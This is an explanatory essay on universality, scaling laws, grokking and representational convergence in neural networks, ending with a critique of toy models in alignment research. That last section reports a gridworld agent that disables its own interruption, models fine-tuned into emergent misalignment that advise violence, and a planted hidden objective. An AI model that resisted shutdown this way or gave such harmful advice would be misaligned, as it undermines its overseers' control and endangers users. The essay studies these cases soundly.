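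Ziyin and colleagues tested this with a specially built perceptron whose inputs were waves of different frequencies. They made the size of the inputs and the target's coefficients fall as powers of the frequency. The loss followed a power law slightly steeper than predicted, which they attribute to starting weights that were small but not infinitesimal. The loss of an ordinary perceptron trained on the raw input did not follow a power law. The theory therefore explains how a power-law spectrum of features produces a power-law loss, but it assumes the spectrum. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether realistic data and architectures produce such spectra.

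### Whether the neglected terms stay small

Landau's theory also began with a symmetry and kept only the lowest powers, and it predicted the wrong exponents for magnets because it ignored fluctuations. The quadratic form avoids that problem because its equation for M is exact even when training uses random batches of examples. The terms dropped from the expansion are a more serious risk.

The theorem guarantees that these terms are negligible while the weights are small. Starting with small weights doesn't keep them small, because the network must change its output by about the size of the target to fit it, and that requires larger weights. As the weights grow during training, the omitted terms grow relative to the quadratic one, whereas the omitted details of a magnet shrink with each round of renormalization. The quadratic form is limited in the same way as the harmonic oscillator, which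 describes a pendulum well only until the swings get large.

A wide network can stay close to the quadratic form until the end of training, as long as the form can represent the target. Suppose d tanh neurons together learn one mode of strength 1, for inputs of size about 1. Each neuron needs to contribute about 1/d, so its weights end up near 1/√d. With 100 neurons, the weights reach 0.1, where tanh differs from a straight line by 0.3%. With four neurons, they reach 0.5, where the difference is 8%.

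The quadratic form fails for some targets at any width. For example, if the inputs are random values of +1 or −1 and the target is the product of three of them, the target is uncorrelated with each input. Every r_k is then zero, so the quadratic form predicts that a tanh perceptron will learn nothing. But the next term in the expansion of tanh, which contains v(u·x)³, correlates with the target, and a wide enough network can use it to learn the target.

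The wait also depends differently on the starting size of the weights. Because that term has four weights in it, small weights grow at a rate proportional to their cube, and the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the square of their starting size. Starting with weights of 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes this plateau about 100 times longer, but makes the wait for a feature in the quadratic form only 1.5 times longer. A term that the expansion neglects can therefore determine whether and when the network learns.

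The numerical evidence fits this picture. Ziyin and colleagues trained a perceptron, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer, along with a quadratic approximation of each, using three training algorithms. The approximations tracked the originals almost exactly when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, but visibly diverged at 0.2. In this main comparison, the targets came from a quadratic form with four features, so the approximation could fit them perfectly. Elsewhere, Ziyin and colleagues saw plateaus that the quadratic form does not explain, which they attribute to the higher-order terms.

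They also list several common components that the theorem does not cover without extra work, including biases, normalization layers, and ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Most practical networks have at least one of these. Stacking layers raises further problems, which they have only begun to address. The quadratic form is a good minimal model of how a single smooth layer begins to learn from small weights, and it shows that quite different layers begin in the same way. It does not show that they go on to learn the same things or that what they learn works on new data.

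### Why the exponents of scaling laws are hard to predict

A neural scaling law is an empirical power law that relates a network's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found such laws for language models over many orders of magnitude. The exponent for computation was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 11%. Developers use these laws to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. The law that Ziyin and colleagues derived instead describes how the loss falls with time during a single training run.

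Yasaman Bahri and colleagues proposed the best-known theory of how the final loss depends on size. It distinguishes two regimes:

- **Variance-limited.** A finite network or dataset differs at random from its infinite limit, and the variance of the difference falls as one over the size. The exponent is therefore 1 for any architecture. This is about as universal as an exponent can be, and it has the same origin as the central limit theorem.
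- **Resolution-limited.** More data or a larger network resolves finer detail in the function to be learned. The exponent depends on the data, either through the number of dimensions in which the examples effectively vary or through the eigenvalues of the network's kernel.

In a simple case, P examples fill a region of D dimensions, and the distance between neighbouring examples is proportional to P^(−1/D). Interpolating linearly between the examples leaves an error proportional to the square of that distance, so the squared error falls as P^(−4/D). Doubling the data therefore halves the squared error when D is 4, but reduces it by only 7% when D is 40.

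The variance-limited regime cannot account for the language-model results, because it predicts an exponent of 1 and the measured exponents are as small as 0.05. The resolution-limited regime could explain them, but only if someone knows the right dimension or eigenvalues beforehand. Those are difficult to measure for text, and a network that learns features changes its kernel during training. For a magnet with short-range forces, by contrast, dimension and symmetry are usually enough to determine the exponents.

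Scaling laws also have several competing explanations. Some theorists attribute them to networks that store more features than they have neurons, and others to tasks that consist of many separate skills whose importance follows a power law. More than one of these explanations could reproduce a measured exponent if its spectrum or dimension can be adjusted. Simon and colleagues add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and the training algorithm as well as on the data. They conclude that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings.

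Power laws in the data may explain why the losses so often follow power laws. Word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and so do the spectra of many kinds of image and sound. But this would explain only the form of the law, because each dataset can have its own exponent. There is therefore no reason to expect the exponents to take a few fixed values, like those of the Ising or XY class.

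### Critical exponents for grokking

Some networks fit their training examples long before they suddenly start to do well on new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. Several physicists have treated it as a phase transition because the improvement is so sudden, and two preprints from 2026 report exponents for it.

The more ambitious study is *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 possible sums for training. In all 30 runs, each with different random choices, the network reached 99% accuracy on the unseen sums between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

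To apply the theory of critical points, they matched quantities in the network to quantities in a magnet:

- The epoch stands for temperature. The critical point is epoch 145, where average accuracy on the unseen sums rises fastest.
- Weight decay stands for the external field.
- The sum of the squared weights stands for magnetization, although it is not zero on either side of the transition.
- The variance of that sum across the 30 runs stands for the susceptibility.

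Fitting power laws to these quantities gave one set of exponents. For a second set, Chen and colleagues carried out a form of Kadanoff's block-spin procedure. Neurons have no positions, so they calculated how strongly each pair interacts through the loss and arranged the neurons in a line, with strongly interacting ones close together. They merged neighbouring pairs, which turned 500 neurons into 250 blocks, and summarized the interactions before and after by two numbers, the average strengths between nearest and second-nearest neighbours. From 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, they estimated how small changes in the two numbers grow when the neurons merge. The two sets of exponents are close:

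| Exponent | Direct fit | Block-spin | Gap | Distance from the critical epoch in the direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (variance of the loss) | 0.549 | 0.556 | 1.2% | 8% to 26% |
| β (sum of squared weights) | 0.545 | 0.503 | 8.3% | 24% to 77% |
| γ (variance of that sum) | 0.480 | 0.438 | 9.7% | 6% to 18% |
| ν (sharpening with size) | 1.400 | 1.444 | 3.1% | – |
| δ (response to weight decay) | 2.001 | 1.870 | 7.0% | 0% |

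The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The fits for α, β and γ each cover only about a threefold range of distances from the critical point, and a curve that is not a power law can easily look like one over so short a range. The fits also use data far from the critical point. In an Ising magnet, data 1% away can already put the estimate of β off by several percent, and the fit for β here begins 24% away.

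All five block-spin exponents follow from two numbers, y_t = 0.692 and y_h = 0.652, so they are not five separate successes either. The two numbers are so close that using 0.67 for both would reproduce all five direct values to within 12%.

The block-spin calculation also lacks most of what makes renormalization informative. Chen and colleagues merged the neurons only once, and nothing in their fit requires the critical epoch to be a fixed point. One of the two growth factors came out as −1.62, which would mean that deviations change sign at every step. They attribute the negative sign to keeping only two interaction strengths, and use the absolute value. Arranging the neurons in a line is also questionable, because the interactions are hardly local. Even after sorting, the closest pairs interact only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones.

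Most importantly, Chen and colleagues note that both directions in the calculation are relevant, meaning that differences grow along each of them. Universality in a magnet comes from the many details whose effects shrink, and this calculation has no such details.

The variance across runs is also a doubtful stand-in for the susceptibility. If every run goes through the same change at a slightly different epoch, this variance will peak during the change whether or not the neurons fluctuate together. The measured peak comes at epoch 118, well before the supposed critical point at epoch 145.

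In physics, the standard check is to vary the size of the system. Chen and colleagues kept the network's width fixed and estimated ν by varying the task, using seven different divisors in place of 97. The divisor is a sensible measure of the size of the problem, but varying it does not test whether the transition sharpens as the number of neurons grows.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) trained networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights and biases, on XOR, which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR has only four possible examples, and Wang used all four for both training and testing. The networks learned suddenly, but they did not grok in the usual sense because there were no new examples to generalize to. Wang cites a companion study that found the same signature in a transformer trained on modular addition with separate test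 examples.

The measurement is based on models of earthquakes. Wang connected the weights in a random graph unrelated to the network's architecture. Whenever the gradient of a weight was above a threshold, 30% of it spilled over to the neighbouring weights, which could push them over the threshold in turn and start an avalanche. The size of the largest avalanche grew as N^D, where N is the number of weights and biases. The exponent D was about 0.90 before the sudden improvement and 1.20 after it. With random numbers in place of the gradients, it was 0.99. From the smallest network to the largest, the largest avalanche would therefore grow about 18-fold before the improvement and 47-fold after it.

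This is decent evidence that gradients become more correlated when the network learns, but the sizes span only a factor of 25, and a change in D between two stages of training does not by itself locate a critical point. Wang leaves the universality class open.

The two preprints measure different quantities, so neither can confirm the other. Chen and colleagues' five exponents describe one network on one family of tasks, and none of them corresponds to Wang's D. Neither preprint shows that different architectures share the same set of critical exponents, which would suggest a universality class.

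Researchers have not settled whether grokking is a continuous transition. In 2024 Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel described it as a first-order transition in a class of two-layer networks. If that also holds for networks like the one Chen and colleagues trained, their transition has no critical exponents that other networks could share.

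## Does it count as universality when separately trained networks learn the same things?

Two separately trained networks often end up representing their inputs in similar ways. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, usually call this universality. Physicists use the word for something stronger. Renormalization explains why xenon and a magnet share critical exponents, identifies the few features that determine those exponents, and predicts which other quantities will agree. Nobody has an explanation of that kind for the similarity between networks, so "representational convergence" is a better name for it. The convergence may still be real and important, but how much of it researchers find depends largely on what they count as the same.

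### Matching neurons

In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained several image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. They looked for neurons in different networks whose activity rose and fell together over many images. Only some features appeared reliably across the networks. Sometimes a group of neurons in one network corresponded to a group in another, even though no individual neurons matched.

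In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out a task together) form across models and tasks. They had found neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several vision networks of different designs, but they called the hypothesis speculative. If it is true, researchers could catalogue features once, much as chemists did with the elements, instead of having to study each important model separately. Simon and colleagues also care about convergence because it would give them confidence that a theory developed for one model transfers to others.

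Single neurons provide only weak evidence of universality in language models. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how closely the activity of every pair of neurons from different models matched over 100 million tokens of text, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts in the other models.

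Single neurons may be the wrong unit to compare, since a network can spread one feature over many of them. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. But in 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data and different random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features matched. A mismatch between two language models is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from the autoencoders.

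### Same noise, same picture

The most striking agreement is between diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Simon and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Huijie Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which a transformer and convolutional models produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise.

If the sampling procedure adds no further randomness, the distribution of images determines which picture each noise pattern should become, so two networks that estimate the distribution accurately must agree. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues found in 2024 that two networks trained on separate sets of photographs also generate nearly the same pictures from the same noise, provided the sets are large enough. With small sets, each network reproduces its own training images.

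These networks converge on what they compute but may compute it differently, just as two correct programs for sorting a list always give the same answer but may use different methods.

### Comparing images with captions

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the stronger claim that networks converge on one shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

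A vision model and a language model have unrelated internal coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared relations between items instead. For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed closest to it. They did the same for the captions in the language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives an overlap of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. This means that the two models share an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap was larger for more capable language models, and took this as a sign of convergence.

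They saw a weaker trend with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares all the similarities between items at once on a scale from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score spuriously higher on such measures because they are wider and deeper. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, with n items and d numbers per item, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 when d is 1,024 and 0.89 when d is 8,192. Depth raises scores because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

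Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images many times and recalculating the score each time. They then moved the zero of the scale to a score that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement.

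Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the number of items. Among 1,024 images, a car may have no very similar neighbour, so the vision and language models both pick whatever is roughly related. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same kind of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

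The overlap between images and text stays steady only if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, which at 1% of 15 million items means comparing lists of 150,000. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones do not continue the original trend on reasoning benchmarks.

Two later papers disagree about what survives:

- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. Different models increasingly chose the same links, which suggests convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. The agreement weakened as You and colleagues required the lengths of the links to match more closely.
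- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links simply join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also argue that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they used a fixed middle or final layer instead, the trend kept its direction.

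Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question, and that part of the drop Koepke and colleagues saw comes from comparing models at a finer scale. This seems right, but it doesn't support the strong form of the hypothesis, which requires agreement at fine scales too. The evidence supports at most the claim that vision and language models agree about broad categories, while models of the same type agree about much more.

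In physics, renormalization explains universality by showing why differences between systems shrink at coarser scales. Networks that agree at coarse scales and disagree at fine ones may seem to show the same thing, but counting more neighbours only loosens the test for agreement. Physicists also agree on what to compare. Two laboratories that measure the exponent β for xenon by different methods should get the same number, but two measures of representational similarity can give opposite trends for the same models.

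### Networks that add

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm a network has learned. The most studied task is modular addition, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by n. Chen and colleagues also used this task in their search for critical exponents.

A network can solve this by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. In the notation of *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), it represents a as the point

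(cos 2πfa/n, sin 2πfa/n)

where f is a whole number called the frequency. Write A and B for the angles of the two numbers. The network can add the angles by multiplying coordinates, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar formula holds for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The right answer scores 1, the maximum. This is the "clock" algorithm.

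A single circle is not precise enough, because with n = 97 and f = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998 out of 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network therefore does the same calculation on several circles with different frequencies and adds the scores. A second circle with f = 20 gives the answer that is off by one only 0.27, which brings its total to 1.27 out of 2. But an answer that is off by five still totals 1.93, so two circles are not enough either.

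In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that use a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. It adds the two points directly instead of multiplying their coordinates. The sum of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, and its length depends on how far apart they are. The score becomes

|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first makes the network less confident about some pairs of numbers than others. For a = 0 and b = 48, with n = 97 and f = 1, the first factor is only 0.016, so the network has to rely on its other circles to determine the answer. Researchers can tell the algorithms apart by checking whether a network's scores depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the architecture could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks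 used both at once.

So two networks with the same task, data and accuracy may use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these algorithms are the same at a more abstract level. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15. The network does something similar, but only approximately. In a pizza network with n = 59, one cluster of neurons has frequency 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.93, a neuron in this cluster that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to numbers four places away. The cluster narrows the answer to a set of numbers spaced about four apart, and clusters with other spacings narrow it further. A clock network shows the same pattern.

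Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider family of tasks, based on groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as modular addition or the ways to shuffle five cards. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group by matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, one kind for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks consistently use such matrices, whatever the group.

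They still called their evidence for universality mixed. They could list every circuit a network might learn, but which of these a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. For n = 97 there are 48 distinct frequencies, so a network that uses five of them could use any of about 1.7 million sets. Other researchers dispute the algorithm itself. Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained to combine shuffles of five and six objects, and concluded that the networks use subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the main one.

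One could reasonably treat the choice of frequencies like the critical temperature of a magnet, which can vary within a universality class. So far, though, researchers have decided which differences to ignore after looking at the networks, and a more abstract description fits more networks. At the most abstract level, all accurate networks count as the same because they add correctly. In physics, renormalization prevents this kind of adjustment by settling in advance which quantities may vary.

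### Where theorists can derive convergence

Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that separately trained copies of one simple kind of network must learn the same representations. They study deep linear networks placed between two fixed matrices that represent the rest of a larger network.

The loss alone does not make separately trained networks learn the same representation. Suppose a network computes W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹, for any invertible matrix T, leaves the output unchanged but turns the hidden representation W₁x into TW₁x. Almost any two optimal solutions therefore have different hidden representations.

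The randomness of training breaks the tie. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small batch of examples. With a small learning rate η, Ziyin and Chuang treat this as minimizing

loss + η × (average squared gradient for a single example)

The second term depends on T. Among the lowest-loss solutions, those that minimize this term all have the same representation, up to rotation and overall size. Every layer of one such network will therefore match every layer of another, even if the networks differ in width and depth and their inputs differ by any invertible linear transformation.

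A small example shows how this works and how easily it fails. Suppose a network has to pass on one input with strength 8 and another with strength 1. The inputs have equal variance, and so does the noise in the two outputs it learns from. The table gives the ratio between the two signals in each hidden layer, depending on whether gradient noise or weight decay breaks the tie:

| Weight matrices | What breaks the tie | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
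|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Gradient noise | 2.83 | – |
| Three | Gradient noise | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Two | Weight decay | 2.83 | – |
| Three | Weight decay | 2 | 4 |

Gradient noise always gives a ratio of the square root of 8, so the networks match. Weight decay spreads the strength evenly over the weight matrices, so the ratio depends on the layer and the depth. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, also proves that weight decay leads to non-universal representations.

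This is a real derivation, and like the one for magnets it identifies changes that would break the agreement. Its conditions are narrow, however, and exclude weight decay, which developers routinely use to train large networks. The proof also requires noisy training labels and prediction errors that do not depend on the input. The second requirement fails if the network cannot represent its target. The mechanism also differs from renormalization, since it involves no coarse-graining and no details whose effects shrink with scale.

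Shi and colleagues prove related results for two other simple models. In one, networks trained with different objectives order the distances between items the same way, but the distances themselves differ. In their experiments, several of the predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Octopus eyes

Simon and colleagues mention another analogy, convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. This seems closer to what happens in neural networks. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes with lenses separately. Biologists explain the similarity by selection, since both kinds of animal needed to see and focusing light onto a sheet of receptors is a good way to do it. They do not explain it by showing that the differences between the animals stop mattering at large scales. The eyes also differ in places.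 Only vertebrates, for example, have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. Similarly, training favours weights that reduce the loss, and two networks with similar tasks and data may find the same features because those features work.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) develop this view in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, which takes its name from a biologist's term for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. They argue that systems have similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap, including their data, architecture and goals. They therefore expect partial agreement and lasting differences. For example, many image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, and less on shape. On the Platonic view, such differences should be errors that fade as models improve.

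The current evidence fits partial agreement better, but much of what Bosch and colleagues cite concerns differences between species or between people. Large networks trained on similar data have far more in common than a bee and a human do.

Overlapping training data weakens the analogy with convergent evolution. Biologists call a similarity convergent only if the species did not inherit it from a common ancestor. Most language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of web text, so they are not independent in this sense. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect image and language models to agree broadly because their internet data overlaps. Similarities between two models may therefore reveal more about their data than about how networks learn in general.

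Agreement that comes from shared data would still be useful, because a researcher who explains a feature in one model could reasonably look for it in another trained on similar data for a similar purpose. But nobody knows how different the second model can be before the feature disappears. For magnets, physicists usually know which changes matter. Simon and colleagues list the corresponding question for neural networks as an open problem: "what are the representation universality classes?" To answer it, researchers would have to choose a measure of similarity, then vary the data, architecture, objective and training procedure separately until the similarity disappears.

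## What do toy models in alignment research lack without a universality argument?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, often use toy models because the system they worry about does not exist yet or misbehaves too rarely to study. Even large networks trained on overlapping data learn only partly similar representations, so researchers need some other reason to expect a toy model's behaviour to carry over to the real system. They have some reasons, but none that shows which details can be ignored, as renormalization does for the Ising model.

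### More features than neurons

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a toy model of superposition, which occurs when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer of m neurons has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others.

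Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a slightly modified version. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are zero. The model compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, at a random strength between 0 and 2. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average squared difference between y and x.

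Two features and one neuron can illustrate the idea. The features have weights of +1 and −1, and b is zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then h is 1 and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, which is correct. The second feature works the same way. The outputs are wrong only when both features are present, because they partly or wholly cancel. If each is present independently with probability p, the average loss is (4/3)p², compared with (4/3)p for a model that stores only one feature. When p is 0.01, superposition makes the loss 100 times smaller.

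The toy model suggests that individual neurons in real networks will often have no clear meaning, which matches what researchers find. It also suggests that searching for sparsely used directions could recover the real features. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this.

### The toy model against real language models

Liu and colleagues tested a numerical prediction. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^(−a). With weak superposition, the model stores roughly the m most common features, and its loss comes from the ones it ignores. The loss then falls with width as m^(−(a−1)), which depends on the data. With strong superposition, the model stores every feature and the loss comes from their overlaps. The typical squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m. This changes only when a is above about 1.5, because rare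 features with larger overlaps then dominate. Doubling the width has these effects:

| Steepness a of the feature frequencies | Fall in loss, weak superposition | Fall in loss, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 24% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |

The exponent of 1 therefore holds for a range of data, for geometric reasons. This is an argument that some details are irrelevant, although it doesn't use renormalization.

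Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on another family, Chinchilla. Their fit includes a constant for the loss that would remain at any width because text is partly unpredictable. Including this constant is one reason these exponents are much larger than Kaplan's 0.05 for computation.

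This is impressive for such a simple model, but an exponent near 1 does not identify the cause, because variance-limited scaling also gives 1, through the central limit theorem. Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between the vectors for different tokens falls roughly as 1/m in real models too, but independent random directions would show the same pattern. The toy model has no transformer layers, so they have to assume that the layers' share of the loss falls at a similar rate. They also had to change the training rule to produce strong superposition in the toy model, and they don't know why language models have it without that change.

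The loss exponent also has limited use for safety. It describes how average error falls with width, but safety researchers want to know which features a particular network has stored and whether a tool has found them all.

### The record of sparse autoencoders

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. People could interpret many of the features, and strengthening the one for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge constantly. So the toy model had led researchers to something real. But the set of features was incomplete. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

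The toy model has a correct list of features because its designers wrote one, but a language model may have no such list. Lauren Greenspan and colleagues, in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that an autoencoder's random starting weights also affect which features it lists.

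Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on practical tasks. In 2025, teams of researchers used them, among other tools, to discover an objective that colleagues had hidden in a language model. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear classifier detected harmful requests better than one built on autoencoder features, and shifted effort away from autoencoders. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried several tools on models with planted habits and got so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of their main results. Their models had about a billion parameters, so this is only modest evidence about larger ones.

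### Grids with off switches

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (DeepMind, 2017) introduced a set of small environments for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. Each environment is a grid of a few dozen squares that isolates one safety problem. In some, the agent's reward differs from a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want.

One grid contains a corridor where the agent has an even chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. If the goal is worth 50 points and each step loses 1, walking straight through earns about 25 points on average, before step penalties, while a detour of a few steps to the button earns nearly 50. An agent that maximizes expected reward will press the button, although the designers want it to accept interruption.

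Like Fisher's argument about sons and daughters, the grid calculation leaves out almost every detail of the agent, but it assumes that the agent maximizes this reward, counts interruption as lost reward, and knows what the button does. The inference that more capable agents will resist being switched off for the same reason depends on these assumptions. Whether a language model meets them is an empirical question that cannot be answered with the grid.

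*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the grids as text to present-day language models. The experimenters wanted the models to treat the grids as new, because a model that recognizes a famous safety test might just imitate safe behaviour. The agents of 2017 knew nothing about the world beyond the grid, so the original toy model cannot represent this possible cause of good behaviour in the target.

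### Models trained to misbehave

Some alignment researchers deliberately train a language model to behave badly, much as biologists breed flies with a particular defect. They call the result a model organism. Although the network is full-sized, it is a toy model of how misbehaviour might arise, because the training is much narrower and more direct than anything a developer would do by accident.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small dataset of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to use violence for quick money. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

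Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and a second language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Only two models scored significantly lower after insecure code in both attempts: DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, by 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B, by 1.0 and 1.2 points. The size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models they trained on it.

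Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, such as deception and flattery, and calculated how much of the remaining room for getting worse each model had used up. On this scale 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The averages show no clear relationship with size:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
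|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

The extreme results need some caution. Ministral-3 also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have altered too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to have much effect. Each combination was trained only once.

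The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Across Domingues and colleagues' models, none of which has more than 70 billion parameters, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that code reliably misaligns only the largest models, while bad advice also misaligns small ones.

Misalignment rates are also hard to compare. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on harmless but odd data and got rates of 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for scatological answers. A rate of 5% after harmful training therefore means little without a control.

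### What the physics argument would supply

Renormalization gives physicists a space that contains both the toy model and its target, a transformation that links them, a short list of relevant variables, numbers that the whole class shares, and an estimate of how fast the neglected details fade. The alignment toy models have few of these:

| | Superposition model | Gridworlds | Emergent misalignment |
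|---|---|---|---|
| Common space | None that includes transformer layers | None | Partial: all are fine-tuned language models |
| Linking transformation | None | None | None |
| Relevant variables | Width, strength of superposition, steepness of frequencies | Unknown | Many candidates |
| Shared numbers | Loss falls roughly as 1/width | None | A rank correlation |
| Bound on neglected details | None | None | None |

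The first two rows show the most basic gap. Reinforcement learning has a theory of state abstraction, which specifies when an agent can treat several situations as one without losing much reward. In principle, one could use it to derive a small environment from a large one, but DeepMind's researchers designed their grids by hand. Researchers who study emergent misalignment repeat the experiment on another model, which is the right thing to do, but the results only cover the models they try.

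Many variables affect emergent misalignment, including the subject of the training data, the length of training, the learning rate, and how well behaved the model was at the start. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added the format of the data to this list. When they rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, the rate of misalignment fell by about half. Every one of these variables might be relevant in the renormalization sense.

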